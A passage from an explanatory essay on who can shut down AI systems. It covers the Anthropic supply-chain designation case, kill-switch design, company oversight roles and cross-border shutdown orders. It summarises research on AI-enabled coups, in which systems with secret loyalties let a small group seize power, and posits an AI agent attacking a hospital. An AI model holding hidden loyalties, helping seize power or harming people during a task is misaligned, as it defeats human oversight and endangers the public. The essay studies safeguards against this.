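Both decisions still stand. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that Lin's permanent injunction covers one designation while the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment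 for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the request was still pending later that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

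### When the off switch counts as a threat

The Pentagon originally argued, in part, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a model already installed on military systems. The government then dropped this argument and said instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

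The fear was understandable, but it conflicts with the aim of the kill-switch bills. National Law Review warns that, under Katsas's reading of the law, the government could treat an ordinary software supplier as a risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. A developer that built the off switch required by the AI Kill Switch Act might therefore give the Pentagon a reason to exclude the company. A court might not take the reasoning that far, but Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a legally required switch is not a supply-chain risk.

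For military systems, the best solution is probably to give the switch to a commander outside the unit that uses the AI system. The developer could report a fault but not stop the system.

### Could an override help someone seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. In the past, a coup needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, but AI systems could replace many of them. The danger would be greatest if the systems were loyal to one leader or had secret loyalties, or if only a few people had access to the most powerful capabilities.

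An override could provide that exclusive access. A president who could stop every advanced system except the government's would gain an advantage over courts, opponents and the press without building anything new. The power to redirect systems would be even more dangerous, because the president would also gain the use of those systems' abilities.

But an override could also prevent a coup if someone other than the leader held it. If a president used AI agents to carry out orders that soldiers had refused, a court that could stop those agents might be the last check. This is a strong reason not to give the power to a single office, and to make shutdown orders apply to the government's own systems as well as private ones.

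Davidson and his colleagues are mostly concerned with systems more capable than today's, so their argument is partly speculative. But the safeguards it supports are fairly easy to adopt. A law can authorise officials to stop a system without letting them give it new instructions, and can require them to notify a court and the legislature of every order. In a small step towards legislative oversight, the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the US House of Representatives plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response, according to Lau and colleagues.

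### The chain of command inside a company

Most shutdowns will start and finish inside a company, with no official involved. In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on how their companies should supervise themselves. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). AP's report on the signing also mentioned a committee of each company's board.

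A company could divide the five tasks among these people. Monitoring staff would detect a problem, and the engineer on call could stop the system without a manager's approval. The external auditor would verify the shutdown. The board committee would approve the restart, which can wait the day that directors may need to assemble. It should also decide in advance which alarms require a stop, which was unclear at OpenAI in September.

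The engineer also needs protection, because somebody who stops a profitable service over a false alarm may fear for their job. A written rule that the company won't punish a reasonable mistake would help more than another committee.

A board committee may not be able to stand up to a determined chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. An external auditor is less exposed to that pressure but normally depends on the company for its fee and access. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that it is also becoming more difficult to understand why models behave as they do, which makes auditing harder.

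The accord is a useful starting point, but a company can ignore it without breaking any law. It also does little for outsiders such as Hugging Face unless they can make the company's on-call engineer respond.

### Whose order prevails across borders?

A government can command only the people, companies and machines within its reach, so its power over an AI system depends heavily on where the system runs. The June order cut off British users because Anthropic is an American company. Britain has a similar power under its Export Control Act 2002, but NEPIC notes that the British rules are mainly meant to stop risky technology from leaving the country. They would be of little use against a foreign model that British companies were already using.

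Courts in different countries can also contradict one another. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. Courts could easily refuse to enforce another country's order to shut down an AI system worldwide.

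Suppose an Irish court orders a data centre in Dublin to stop an American company's AI agent, while the US government invokes the Defense Production Act to keep it running. The company's head office would probably obey the US government, but the staff in Dublin would probably obey the court because the police could come to the building, and the agent would then stop if it ran only there.

If a system runs in one place, an order to stop it will usually prevail over an order to continue, because a single host can end the service. An order to continue will usually prevail once there are copies in many countries, because every government would have to act to shut the system down, and one that refuses can keep it running. A shutdown therefore depends more on diplomacy as a system spreads.

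It would help if governments agreed in advance to carry out one another's urgent requests for a day or two, then let their own courts decide. They would be more likely to accept this if the requesting country had to share its evidence and could ask only for a particular system to stop. Without those limits, a government could use a false alarm to shut down a foreign competitor.

The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel doesn't let either government command the other's companies. But if an agent running in China attacked an American hospital, American officials could ask Beijing to stop it, and Beijing could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. Chinese officials might not know whose agent it was, just as OpenAI at first didn't recognise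 its own. The Americans would need to send the network addresses and times of the attack so a Chinese hosting company could find the right machines.
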